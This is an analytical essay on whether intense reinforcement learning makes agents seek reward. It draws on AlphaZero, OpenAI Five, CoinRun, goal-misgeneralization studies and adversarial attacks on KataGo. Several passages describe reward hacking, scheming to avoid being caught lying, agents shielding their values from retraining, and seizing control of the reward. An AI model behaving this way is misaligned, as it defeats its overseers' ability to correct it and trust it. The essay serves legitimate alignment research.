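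When seeking reward and pursuing the task earn the same reward, simplicity can decide which one training favours. Training often includes some pressure towards simpler policies, such as the penalty on large parameters in AlphaZero's loss. In chess, a reward-seeker needs all the skill of an agent that plays to win, plus some representation of the scoring, so this pressure should count against it. A commenter on *Physics of RL* argues similarly that training should not favour reward-seeking where it depends on the local skill anyway and only adds overhead. With thousands of kinds of task, simplicity could instead favour reward-seeking, because one general motive might be simpler than thousands of specific ones. Turner acknowledges something similar, writing that in a broad curriculum every task may reinforce thoughts about reward, while only a few reinforce any given task-specific habit. He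 adds that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities.

The model also treats each disposition as a label on an episode, but an update strengthens everything that went into the answer. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner had a language model write answers under one prompt and then trained it on those answers under a different one. The language model became more inclined to hack rewards even though the outcome labels were perfect. The reasoning in about 50% of the training examples mentioned a test case, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests. Training on the correct answers probably also reinforced the way of thinking behind them. The result shows that checking outcomes perfectly is not enough to control what training teaches, but it does not show that ordinary training on a perfect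 reward has this effect, because changing the prompt is an unusual procedure.

### Rewards that training never reaches

Turner's other main argument would apply even if reward and task diverged somewhere. Textbook theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest possible reward, which seems to imply that enough training always ends in reward maximization. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If an extremely rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world, its value eventually spreads back to wherever the agent is, and the best policy is to go and take it.

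The guarantee requires the algorithm to account for every state and action. Real agents learn from what they have tried, and an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to real agents "even in spirit".

Turner has since applied this point to game-playing agents. He suggests that AlphaZero presumably does not play perfect chess, so even a very intensely trained agent fails to collect all the available reward. In a more extreme hypothetical about AlphaStar, a glitch in StarCraft II gives a million units of reward to any agent that performs one particular sequence of 300 precise actions. A policy that did this would score far higher than any other, but training would never produce it, because the updates use only games the agent has played. Even an agent with a 90% chance of taking each correct action would complete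 the sequence about once in 50 trillion attempts. Turner thinks more training might not help either, since the agent could settle on familiar strategies so fast that its chance of finding the glitch keeps shrinking. He adds that he has not checked the mathematics.

In the model, g counts only the extra reward that appears in sampled episodes. A scoring flaw that no episode reaches adds nothing to g, however much reward it would give. The argument therefore doesn't require a perfect reward, but it makes safety depend on what the agent happens to try.

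It is less clear how this applies to thoughts, since a way of thinking may not require 300 precise steps. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Wei Dai imagines an agent that receives its own reward as an input. Out of curiosity, the agent might notice that its behaviour affects the reward and ask itself whether to try to raise it. Dai thinks training would then favour agents that answer yes. Quintin Pope replies that the learning algorithm "is not that clever": if the agent never tries answering yes, no update pushes it in that direction. Matthew Gray counters that the agent might be hooked the first time it considers trying harder for reward. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five did not receive their reward as an input, so Dai's scenario would have been hard to start in their case. A language model does not need that input, since it has already learned that training has graders.

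### Replies from Christiano, Finnveden, Byrnes and Ngo

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems from human preferences, defended the selection argument in the same discussion. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to select for that behavior over time. He did not think limited exploration would change this. In his view, an agent would learn to value the task instead of the reward only if the two were perfectly aligned in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

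The model supports him on this point. If every batch of episodes contains reward-seeking behaviour that earns slightly more reward, training will find the gap through ordinary variation, without the agent having to discover anything unusual.

Lukas Finnveden distinguished two kinds of imperfect reward. In the first, the reward follows the task almost exactly, except in rare situations where the agent could gain a great deal, for example by seizing control of the reward. He found it plausible that incomplete exploration would leave such an agent attached to the task. In the second, small deviations are always present. When an AI is trained on human ratings, for example, it can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the rater will score highest. Finnveden thought Turner's argument was much less plausible in this second case. Judging by the numbers in the table, his concern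 is reasonable even for a gap of a thousandth.

Steven Byrnes replied that the outcome also depends on what the agent learns first. In its early examples, reward and task completion coincide, so the agent may come to want to complete the task, to get the reward, or both. If it mostly wants to complete the task and understands its own training, it may deliberately avoid situations in which the two no longer coincide, much as people avoid addictive drugs because they fear what they would come to want. Byrnes also pointed out that full exploration would include the agent dropping an anvil on its own head, so any sensible design must let it leave some things untried. He accepted Finnveden's point, other things being equal, but noted that regularization, for example, could favour one policy even if another had consistently earned slightly more reward. He did not mean this to be reassuring, since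 an agent that protects its values from further training might be protecting the wrong ones.

Deliberate avoidance cannot explain the games, because nothing suggests that AlphaZero, OpenAI Five or AlphaStar understood that they were in training. Richard Ngo made a simpler point that could explain them. Even if an agent never chooses what to avoid, incomplete exploration may leave it with goals other than reward long before training converges on the optimal policy. He asked why Christiano would treat that policy as the case that matters most. This is a fair question about a training run that stops after a fixed number of updates, although Christiano's side can answer that more intense training brings the agent closer to the optimal policy.

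Christiano's condition is extremely demanding in most settings, but chess satisfies it almost exactly. OpenAI Five's shaped reward did not, because an agent that cared only about winning would have skipped gold that was not worth collecting and so earned less reward. Training therefore favoured dispositions suited to earning the shaped reward over ones suited to winning.

A reward-seeker would have scored well, but so would an agent with habits for collecting gold, killing towers and winning fights, and those habits require no concept of reward. They were far easier for OpenAI Five to find because it started from random parameters. That starting point explains its lack of visible reward-seeking better than a match between reward and task does.

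## The case that game results cannot reveal reward-seeking

When the reward gap is zero, training does not favour a reward-seeker, and an observer cannot identify one from its play. In chess, an agent that wants the recorded +1 and an agent that wants checkmate have the same best moves in every position. AlphaZero's games would have looked the same with either motive. Strong, ordinary-looking play therefore does not rule out reward-seeking.

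### How much an uneventful record is worth

By Bayes' rule, an uneventful record is weak evidence against reward-seeking if reward-seekers rarely behave oddly. Suppose someone thinks, before looking at any games, that training as intense as AlphaZero's has a 20% chance of producing a reward-seeker. Suppose also that 5% of reward-seekers would do something noticeably odd, and that agents playing to win never would. Out of 1,000 such agents, 200 would be reward-seekers, and 10 of those would behave oddly. Of the 990 agents with uneventful records, 190 would be reward-seekers, or about 19%. If 80% of reward-seekers behaved oddly, only 40 of the 840 agents with uneventful records would be reward-seekers, or about 5%.

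In general, if p is the starting estimate and d is the chance that a reward-seeker would have shown itself, the estimate after an uneventful record is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Chance d that a reward-seeker would have shown itself | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 5% | 49% | 19% | 0.95% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 17% | 5% | 0.2% |

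The dispute is therefore about d, which is the product of three chances: that the reward and the task differ somewhere in the games, that the agent exploits the difference, and that somebody recognises what it is doing. If those chances were 20%, 50% and 50%, d would be 5%. For AlphaZero the first chance is close to zero, since reward and result differ only in games that reach the length limit. The third is probably low for all three systems, because their developers do not appear to have looked for reward-seeking.

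AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, but they are not independent tests, because whatever hides a reward-seeker in the first game also hides it in the last. For the same reason, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are not three independent observations. Even if they were, with d at 5% for each, three uneventful records would lower an estimate of 20% only to about 18%.

In OpenAI Five's matches, a reward-seeker could have collected gold at the expense of the match, but an agent with a mere habit of collecting gold would have done the same. If the two are equally likely to do it, neither seeing this behaviour nor failing to see it should change the estimate. To raise d in a useful way, a situation has to make a reward-seeker act differently from every other kind of agent that training might have produced.

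### Why more training on the same games does not help

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues formalise the problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Their running example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which usually lies in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, a goal that calls for the same behaviour as the true one in most of training. They call a maze *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Such mazes, they write, "never offer a training signal against optimally pursuing the proxy goal".

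Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and returns run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner does perfectly in 99% of mazes and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the optimum, it could produce this mouse. In a new set of mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, the same mouse might miss nearly all the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, which shows that such a policy can exist but not that training is likely to find it.

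If "get a +1 recorded" is the proxy and "win" is the true goal, no ordinary chess game distinguishes the two. The share of distinguishing games is then zero rather than 1%, so the result applies even to training that reaches the exact optimum. Intense training on such games is therefore no evidence that the agent is not a reward-seeker.

Adversarial training can reduce an agent's reliance on ordinary proxies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have an adversary pick the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. These include mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so the mouse learns to look for it. In their experiments, methods of this kind resisted the proxy better than standard training did, though not in every case. The method assumes that the reward is reliable in the mazes the adversary picks. That assumption fails when the proxy is the reward itself, because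 a game can distinguish winning from the recorded score only if the record is wrong, and training on that record would teach the agent to lose. Experimenters can use such games to look for reward-seeking, but they cannot train it away with the recorded reward.

Byrnes attributes the difficulty to the inputs that reward functions use. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He counts almost every reward function in the literature, including those used for Atari games and Go. Such a function gives the same reward for the same behaviour, whatever the motive. He is mainly worried about future systems much more capable than game players, for which a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for being caught lying. Since no overseer catches every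 lie, he expects these systems to learn to avoid being caught. A commonly proposed safeguard is that training favours simple policies, and "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that simplicity might decide between the two if there were no evidence at all, but that such an AI will have seen sneaky behaviour rewarded. In chess there is no evidence either way, so on his account simplicity could decide the matter.

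He also gives the example of a prisoner who tries to escape several times, and the guards catch and punish him each time. Then a riot leaves the guards dead, the front door open and a bus waiting outside. Nobody would expect the earlier punishments to have cured him of wanting to leave. Similarly, years of good conduct in a place with no way out are weak evidence about what someone wants.

### Agents that lack the concept

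AlphaZero and OpenAI Five probably could not have sought reward in the belief-based sense in any case. To do so, an agent has to represent the reward or its source, and each of these agents learned everything it knew from one game. Nothing in a chess position or a list of Dota 2 heroes refers to training, a scorer or a world outside the match. AlphaZero's estimate of how a game will end comes closest to a representation of reward, but people dispute whether it qualifies. AlphaStar also learned from human games, but those contained only StarCraft.

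Byrnes makes a similar point about game-playing programs in general. He gives the example of a program that a graduate student evolved to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. It learned to win by default by requesting moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. Byrnes describes the program's objective as sociopathic, because nothing counts except winning. He considers the program harmless because it does not know that the real world exists, and because programmers can patch each exploit as it appears. On this view, the game-playing agents were safe mainly because they were confined, rather than because of their motives.

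AlphaZero's lack of a concept of reward makes its game record even less informative about intense training. Suppose the hypothesis is that intense training produces reward-seeking in agents able to represent reward, and that there is only a 10% chance that AlphaZero could do so. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that AlphaZero's games would have revealed reward-seeking then falls from 5% to 0.5%. Seeing no sign of it would lower a 20% estimate of the hypothesis's probability only to about 19.9%.

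It is reasonable to be very confident that AlphaZero was not a reward-seeker, and to start from a probability of 1% or less that it was, instead of 20%. That confidence comes from knowing how DeepMind built the system, and its uneventful record adds almost nothing. The same confidence does not extend to language models, because they already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Byrnes accepts that keeping an AI ignorant of its situation would work in principle, but he doubts that such an AI could be useful enough to help protect the world against more capable ones.

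### What CoinRun shows about separating goals

Researchers can learn more about an agent's goal by changing the game to separate things that always occurred together in training. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on computer-generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

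Scores alone could have hidden this by making the agent appear to seek the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a scripted player that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Much of the difference might come from the trained agent's ability to avoid monsters and lava.

The two parts of Langosco and colleagues' agents had learned different goals. The actor chooses the moves, while the critic estimates future reward during training and guides the actor's updates. The critic gave high values to the end of a level, and across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, so an actor with the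 same goal would have stayed there. Instead, the agent kept running right, through the wall, in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

Other experiments by the same group produced similar results. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. Nobody could have predicted this from training, because the target had always been both yellow and a diagonal line.

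Both sides of the argument about games can use CoinRun. It supports Turner's view that training strengthens whatever accompanied the reward, because the agents ran past the coin, the only object that had ever given them reward. An agent that knew where its reward came from and wanted it would have stopped for the coin. For the sceptics, it is a clear case in which high reward during training misled observers about what the agents had learned, even though the reward was accurate throughout. It also shows that the choice between "wants to win" and "wants reward" is too narrow, since these agents wanted neither the coin nor the reward, if "wanted" is the right word.

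In CoinRun, however, the reward moved with the coin, so the task and the reward were never separated. That made it simple to correct the agents' behavior by varying the coin's position in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere.

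### Agents that watch the score

Some agents learn video games from the same picture a human player sees, which often includes the score, so they could in principle come to care about that number. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, with reward for moving forward. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, showed that the agent relied heavily on the scoreboard and timer in the corner. An agent that could see only the scoreboard reached the same training reward of 5,000. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average reward on 11 unseen levels rose by about 10%, from 1,130 to 1,250, for one of the two networks they tested.

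This is unlikely to be reward-seeking. The agent was rewarded for distance, not for the number displayed, and the levels ran the same way each time. It could therefore use the timer to track how far it had got through a sequence of moves it had more or less memorised. Covering the timer pushed the agent to learn something about the levels.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, came closer to testing whether an agent pursues the number itself. Their agent played Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, and the displayed score was often as prominent in the saliency maps as the agent's own character. They considered two explanations. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or it might be using the score to look up its next move, since Amidar is also predictable. They then changed the display in four ways while the game ran on as usual:

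- They reset the score to zero every 5 to 20 timesteps.
- They replaced it with a random number at similar intervals.
- They froze it for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and counted down.

The agent earned a different amount of reward under each change, usually because it died early, and its play suffered most clearly when the displayed numbers appeared out of order. This fits an agent that uses the score to track where it is in the game. But the agent could not raise the displayed score by playing badly in any of the four versions, so it never had to choose between a higher score and playing well.

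Atrey and colleagues also advise against inferring motives from saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps, and found that the papers gave more direct experimental evidence for only 3 of them. In Amidar, the maps looked much the same whether or not altering the score had damaged the agent's play.

In one case, an agent did appear to pursue a display. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where keys open chests and opening a chest is the only thing that earns reward. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents kept collecting keys they did not need. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of the keys it already held, which appear in the top right corner of the screen. It had presumably learned to move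 towards anything that looked like a key.

Score displays can also mislead networks trained to predict reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined such networks, which made their predictions from game images. In Seaquest, where the score changes as soon as a player earns points, the network could detect that the digits had changed, and its predictions became much noisier when the score was removed. In Breakout, the network relied on the ball, and removing the score had no effect. These networks do not choose actions, so they have no motives to test, but they show how easily a learner can come to use a scoreboard as a stand-in for reward.

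### Does an invisible motive matter?

People who defend the games as evidence can accept nearly all of this argument and still hold the narrow claim. If a reward-seeking AlphaZero would play the same moves as any other AlphaZero, its users are no worse off for not knowing which one they have. The narrow claim therefore holds as a claim about safety, because it depends only on the agents' behavior and not on whether they were seeking reward.

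The sceptics can also accept the intermediate claim, that intense training is safe for any agent under the same two conditions. If the safety depends on those conditions, they must hold for as long as anyone uses the agent. AlphaZero easily meets that requirement because it will never do anything except output chess moves, but an agent that moves from training into other work does not. Carlsmith's two engineers, one working for good widgets and the other for good reviews, would behave differently once the reviews became inaccurate or stopped, and a manager who has only watched them under accurate reviews cannot tell what will happen then. The intermediate claim covers training but not what the agent does afterwards, when its motive might start to matter.

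Reward-seeking cannot be tested in ordinary games, because any way an agent plays them is compatible with it, but an experimenter can build other games that would test it. The complaint that the sceptics have made the hypothesis impossible to disprove is therefore right only about ordinary games. For AlphaZero, it still seems sensible to prefer the simpler view that it plays to win.

### A test that could tell the motives apart

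The chess test with the faulty recorder has the right form, but it is hard to run on an agent trained from scratch, because the agent would know nothing about the fault. Adding a score display after training does not solve this, since to the agent the display is just unfamiliar input. Including a display of random numbers during training does not help either, because an agent that has learned to ignore the display will go on ignoring it when it conflicts with winning, whatever its motive. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes agents that learned to copy an expert's moves from game images with a strip of extra pixels at the top. The agents focused on these pixels when they encoded the expert's move, but the saliency maps looked clearly different when the pixels were random, as one would expect of agents that had to watch the game. If the display is accurate during training,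 the agent may use it as a cue, as in Sonic and Amidar, and then follow it for that reason alone.

A better design would teach the agent what the display means without rewarding it for acting on that knowledge. For chess it could go as follows:

1. Put a light beside the board. When it is green, the recorder gives +1 to the winner. When it is red, the recorder gives +1 to the loser.
2. Show the agent finished games between other players under both colours, and train it to predict the recorded score. Continue this throughout, so that it does not forget the rule.
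3. Train it to play by reinforcement learning, always with the light green. Winning and the recorded +1 then never differ in any game it plays.
4. Stop all training, turn the light red, and give the agent positions in which one move delivers checkmate and another lets the opponent deliver it.

Suppose each test position has 30 legal moves. An agent that plays to win gives checkmate, and a reward-seeker picks the move that gets it checkmated. An agent merely confused by the red light might choose at random, picking the losing move about 3% of the time. A second light with no meaning would show how much any change to the input disrupts play. The experimenters would also need to confirm that the agent still predicts the score correctly under the red light, because otherwise a negative result would be uninformative.

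They would also need an agent deliberately trained to follow the light, so that they could measure how often the test detects reward-seekers. If it detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of other agents, a positive result would raise the estimated probability that an agent is a reward-seeker from 20% to about 67%, and a negative result would lower it from 20% to about 5%. The test could miss a reward-seeking network that picks moves without planning, because the network might never have learned how to lose on purpose.

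Running the same test after one, ten and a hundred times as much self-play would directly address the question about training intensity. The reward matches the task in every training game, the agent cannot touch the recorder, and it knows about the scoring rule before reinforcement learning starts, as a language model does. If the share of losing moves under the red light rose with the amount of self-play, that would be evidence against the intermediate claim. If the share stayed near 3% or below while the deliberately trained agent failed as expected, the game evidence would support something stronger than the narrow claim. The contrastive-belief experiments of Højmark and colleagues already do something comparable for language models.

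Published runs of such a test on game-playing agents are hard to find, even in work since 2025. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses part of the necessary method. It trained agents on versions of Pong that look the same but reward different things, then gave 20 agents 100 trials each in which they could play only one of two balls. It also swapped the balls' colours to check whether the agents were responding to colour alone. The trials measure what an agent prefers, but both balls are objects in the game, and neither stands for the score.

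In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents direct access to part of their reward. The agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They earned reward for reaching the goal and for relieving three "needs" that grew over time. Some agents also had an action that reset all the needs at once. Only 2 of 80 training runs with this action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Agents could earn at most 0.75 per episode from relieving needs, and Metoyer calculated afterwards that reaching the goal would have earned them more in every layout he sampled.

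This is not the missing test, because the reset action was available and rewarded throughout training. The updates strengthened it directly, so an agent could come to press it without any idea of what a reward is. The agents' choices also remained close to random, which suggests that the extra reward stopped them from learning, not that they had learned to prefer it. In the grid world with the door, a penalty of 0.1 for each press was enough to restore performance on the task in every run.

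## The case that AlphaZero already maximizes reward

Observers usually have to infer a trained agent's goals, because its decisions come from a network that nobody designed in detail. AlphaZero is a partial exception. Its developers wrote the tree search that chooses its moves, and the search ranks moves by their predicted results. The result of the game is also the reward, so some people conclude that AlphaZero maximizes reward by construction, regardless of how it plays.

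### How the search picks a move

Each of the 800 simulations that AlphaZero runs before a training move has three steps:

1. The search starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree it has built so far, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the highest score under the formula below.
2. The network estimates the outcome from the new position. If the game has ended there, the search uses the actual result under the rules instead.
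3. The search adds that number to the running average for every move on the path.

score(a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the probability the network gives to move a in position s, Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that took that move, N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search chooses the same way, but from the opponent's side. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula with constants carried over from AlphaZero. The multiplier c is 1.25 + ln((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652), so it stays close to 1.25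 until a search has run many thousands of simulations.

In matches, AlphaZero plays the move its search visited most. The search averages its evaluations of positions, whereas traditional chess engines such as Stockfish pass the value of the single best line back to the current position. Silver and colleagues point out that the traditional method also passes back the largest evaluation error, while errors tend to cancel out in an average. They suggest that averaging lets AlphaZero use a powerful but error-prone network. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

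In one published game against Stockfish, AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a knight. Stockfish's eighteenth move cut off the protection of the knight, which stood next to the black king. AlphaZero could have moved it to a square that its queen guarded, but it moved a rook instead, and the king took the knight. That left AlphaZero a knight and a pawn behind. Twenty moves later, it had a rook against Stockfish's last knight but was two pawns behind.

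To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the search has run 100 simulations in that position, with results scored from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

| | Save the knight | Move the rook |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability P | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Visits so far | 85 | 5 |
| Average result Q | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Score | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The rook move has the worse average, but the search has hardly tried it, so its score is higher and it gets the next simulation. That simulation runs past the capture of the knight to a position where the black king is exposed, and the network estimates the expected result at 0.75. The rook move's average rises to (5 × 0.45 + 0.75) / 6 = 0.50, and its score to about 0.68. If later simulations also return about 0.75, the rook move gets more than 600 of the 800 visits, and AlphaZero plays it. The search never counts pieces, so the lost knight matters only if it lowers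 the network's estimate of the result.

### Gwern's argument and Turner's reply

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued, in online exchanges with Turner, that a system like AlphaZero optimizes reward directly. Tree search converges on the best possible play as the number of simulations grows. With enough simulations, the search would reach the end of every line of play and score each one by its true result, so errors in the network's estimates would no longer affect the choice of move. On this view, the network is a cache of answers that the search would otherwise have to work out again, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes.

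Gwern also points out that Go and chess programs that use this kind of search are known for giving up territory or pieces when ahead, to make the win more certain, and for taking big risks when behind. The search passes back wins and losses but not margins, so a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by fifty. Gwern expects that the same search would also lose on purpose if losing earned the reward.

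Turner replies that training an evaluator on a reward signal and then searching with it does not make the whole system optimize that signal. The evaluator may track things that accompanied reward in past games, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger". He would agree with Gwern about a system that got most of its strength from explicit search over rewards, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computation. But he notes that AlphaZero was still extremely good without search. He also says his essay's lesson covers AlphaZero, despite the limit he put on the essay's analysis.

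Gwern and Turner disagree partly about words. Gwern uses "optimizes reward" to describe what the search computes and would converge on, while Turner uses it to describe whatever drives most of the system's actual choices. Turner suspects that they use the phrase differently. Neither disputes the formula or the training loop. If the evaluator has learned to track winning, which is one of the possibilities Turner lists, it makes no difference in ordinary chess which of them is right.

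They do disagree about how much the true result contributes to a decision. If a share f of the simulations through a move reach the end of a game, then

Q = f × (average true result) + (1 − f) × (average network estimate)

Given one minute per move, AlphaZero examined about 4.8 million positions each move. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 24 million sequences of just five half-moves, so f must be close to zero in the opening even though the search is selective. Near checkmate, f can approach 1. Gwern's description is therefore most accurate in the endgame, and Turner's in the opening. Gwern can answer that the network learned its estimates from true results.

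An experiment could separate the two views by leaving the trained network alone and reversing the rule by which the search scores finished games, so that a checkmate counts as a loss for the player who delivers it. A move that gives checkmate would then average 0, and the program would avoid it. Ten moves earlier, f, the share of evaluations that come from finished games, might be 0.1, and the network's average estimate 0.8. Reversing the rule would lower Q from 0.82 to 0.72, which would often be too little to change the move. In the opening, nothing would change. More search would extend the effect backwards from the end of the game, as Gwern predicts, but with any practical amount of search the network would still determine most moves.

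The scoring rule in the search is also the closest thing AlphaZero has to a belief about what earns reward. So by the belief-based definition, AlphaZero seeks reward in a limited sense, mostly near the end of the game. It can do this without knowing that it is in training or that anyone is scoring it.

How well a network plays without search cannot settle the argument. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo, an open-source program trained much like AlphaZero, plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search. With 4,096 simulations per move, it is much stronger than the best humans. Turner could cite the first estimate, but KataGo's network learned its moves by imitating the search, so Gwern would call it a good cache. The network's mistakes are more informative, because they can show whether it misjudges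 who is winning or is pursuing something other than winning.

### What the chess networks learned

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network. At many points in training, they fitted simple linear models, called probes, to predict quantities such as mobility (how freely the pieces can move) from the network's internal activations. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the raw board, so the network was computing something related to them. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run.

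McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimate of a game's outcome from sets of these concepts. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on material, meaning which pieces each side had left. King safety and mobility became important predictors only relatively late.

Turner's view fits the early network, which relied heavily on material, which often goes with winning. The later change fits Gwern's view, since training on true results pushed the network's estimate towards subtler signs of who would win. But the weight on material doesn't show whether the network values pieces or uses them as evidence, because a network that only predicted results would also count pieces. McGrath and colleagues add that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and that the concepts only partly reconstruct what the network has learned.

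*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to humans and turned them into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. It lists different objectives as one reason AlphaZero and humans see chess differently, since AlphaZero is trained to evaluate positions accurately, assuming optimal play. That describes the training target, and the study did not test whether the network has a goal of its own.

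Research on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, suggests that the program's neural network may do some planning itself, rather than only remembering while the tree search plans. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) tested the network without tree search on tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. The study used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another input and measures how the output changes. Activity on squares where pieces would land several moves later had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. Switching off a single connection that carried this information also made the correct move much less likely.

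Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles whose solutions the network seems to find and then forget, and concluded that learned preferences override the look-ahead in these cases.

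Look-ahead inside the network supports Gwern's view, because it suggests that training on the search's output taught the network some of the search's method as well as its answers. The forgotten puzzles support Turner's view, because the network sometimes plays a habitual move even when it has worked out a better one. None of these studies identifies the goal of the look-ahead. A network could look seven moves ahead to reach checkmate, to win a queen, or to reach a familiar type of position.

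### Opponents that beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues searched for KataGo's mistakes by training opponents to beat it. Each opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but could not see the parameters.

The first opponent to succeed exploited the way games were scored. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them, but the automatic scoring used in KataGo's training usually leaves them on the board. The opponent secured one corner and scattered stones through the area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, as a human might with the game apparently won, and the opponent passed too. The scattered stones kept KataGo's territory from counting, so KataGo lost. The opponent was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo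 played without search.

This seems to support Turner, since the network lost the reward by doing what usually goes with winning. Wang and colleagues checked whether KataGo was following human scoring and found that the options for human-like play were off. KataGo's training had varied the scoring rules from game to game and told the network which ones applied, so it had the chance to learn when passing was safe, but it learned the rules imperfectly.

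The trick also shows the search doing what Gwern describes. Two passes in a row end the game, so even a short search can reach a true result. When KataGo used eight simulations per move, the opponent's win rate fell to 15%. It recovered to 88% when the opponent used a more accurate model of KataGo's play, which needed much more compute. When KataGo was given a hand-written rule against early passing, the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

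Wang and colleagues then trained a new opponent against this protected version. It found the *cyclic attack*, which lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. More search by KataGo made the attack less successful but did not stop it. With 10 million simulations, KataGo took over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware and still lost most of its games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and amateurs could easily beat the attacker. One of the researchers learned the attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

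KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but further training restored much of its success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training attackers and training KataGo for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network with a different type, a vision transformer. Newly trained attackers beat all three defences, mostly with variants of the cyclic attack.

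| Version of KataGo | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Passing trick | None | 99.9% |
| Original | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original | Cyclic | 1 million | 82% |
| Original | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on cyclic positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
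| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |

AlphaZero's design has the same kind of weakness. Wang and colleagues cite a parallel project that attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when the replica played without search, and 65% when it used 800 simulations.

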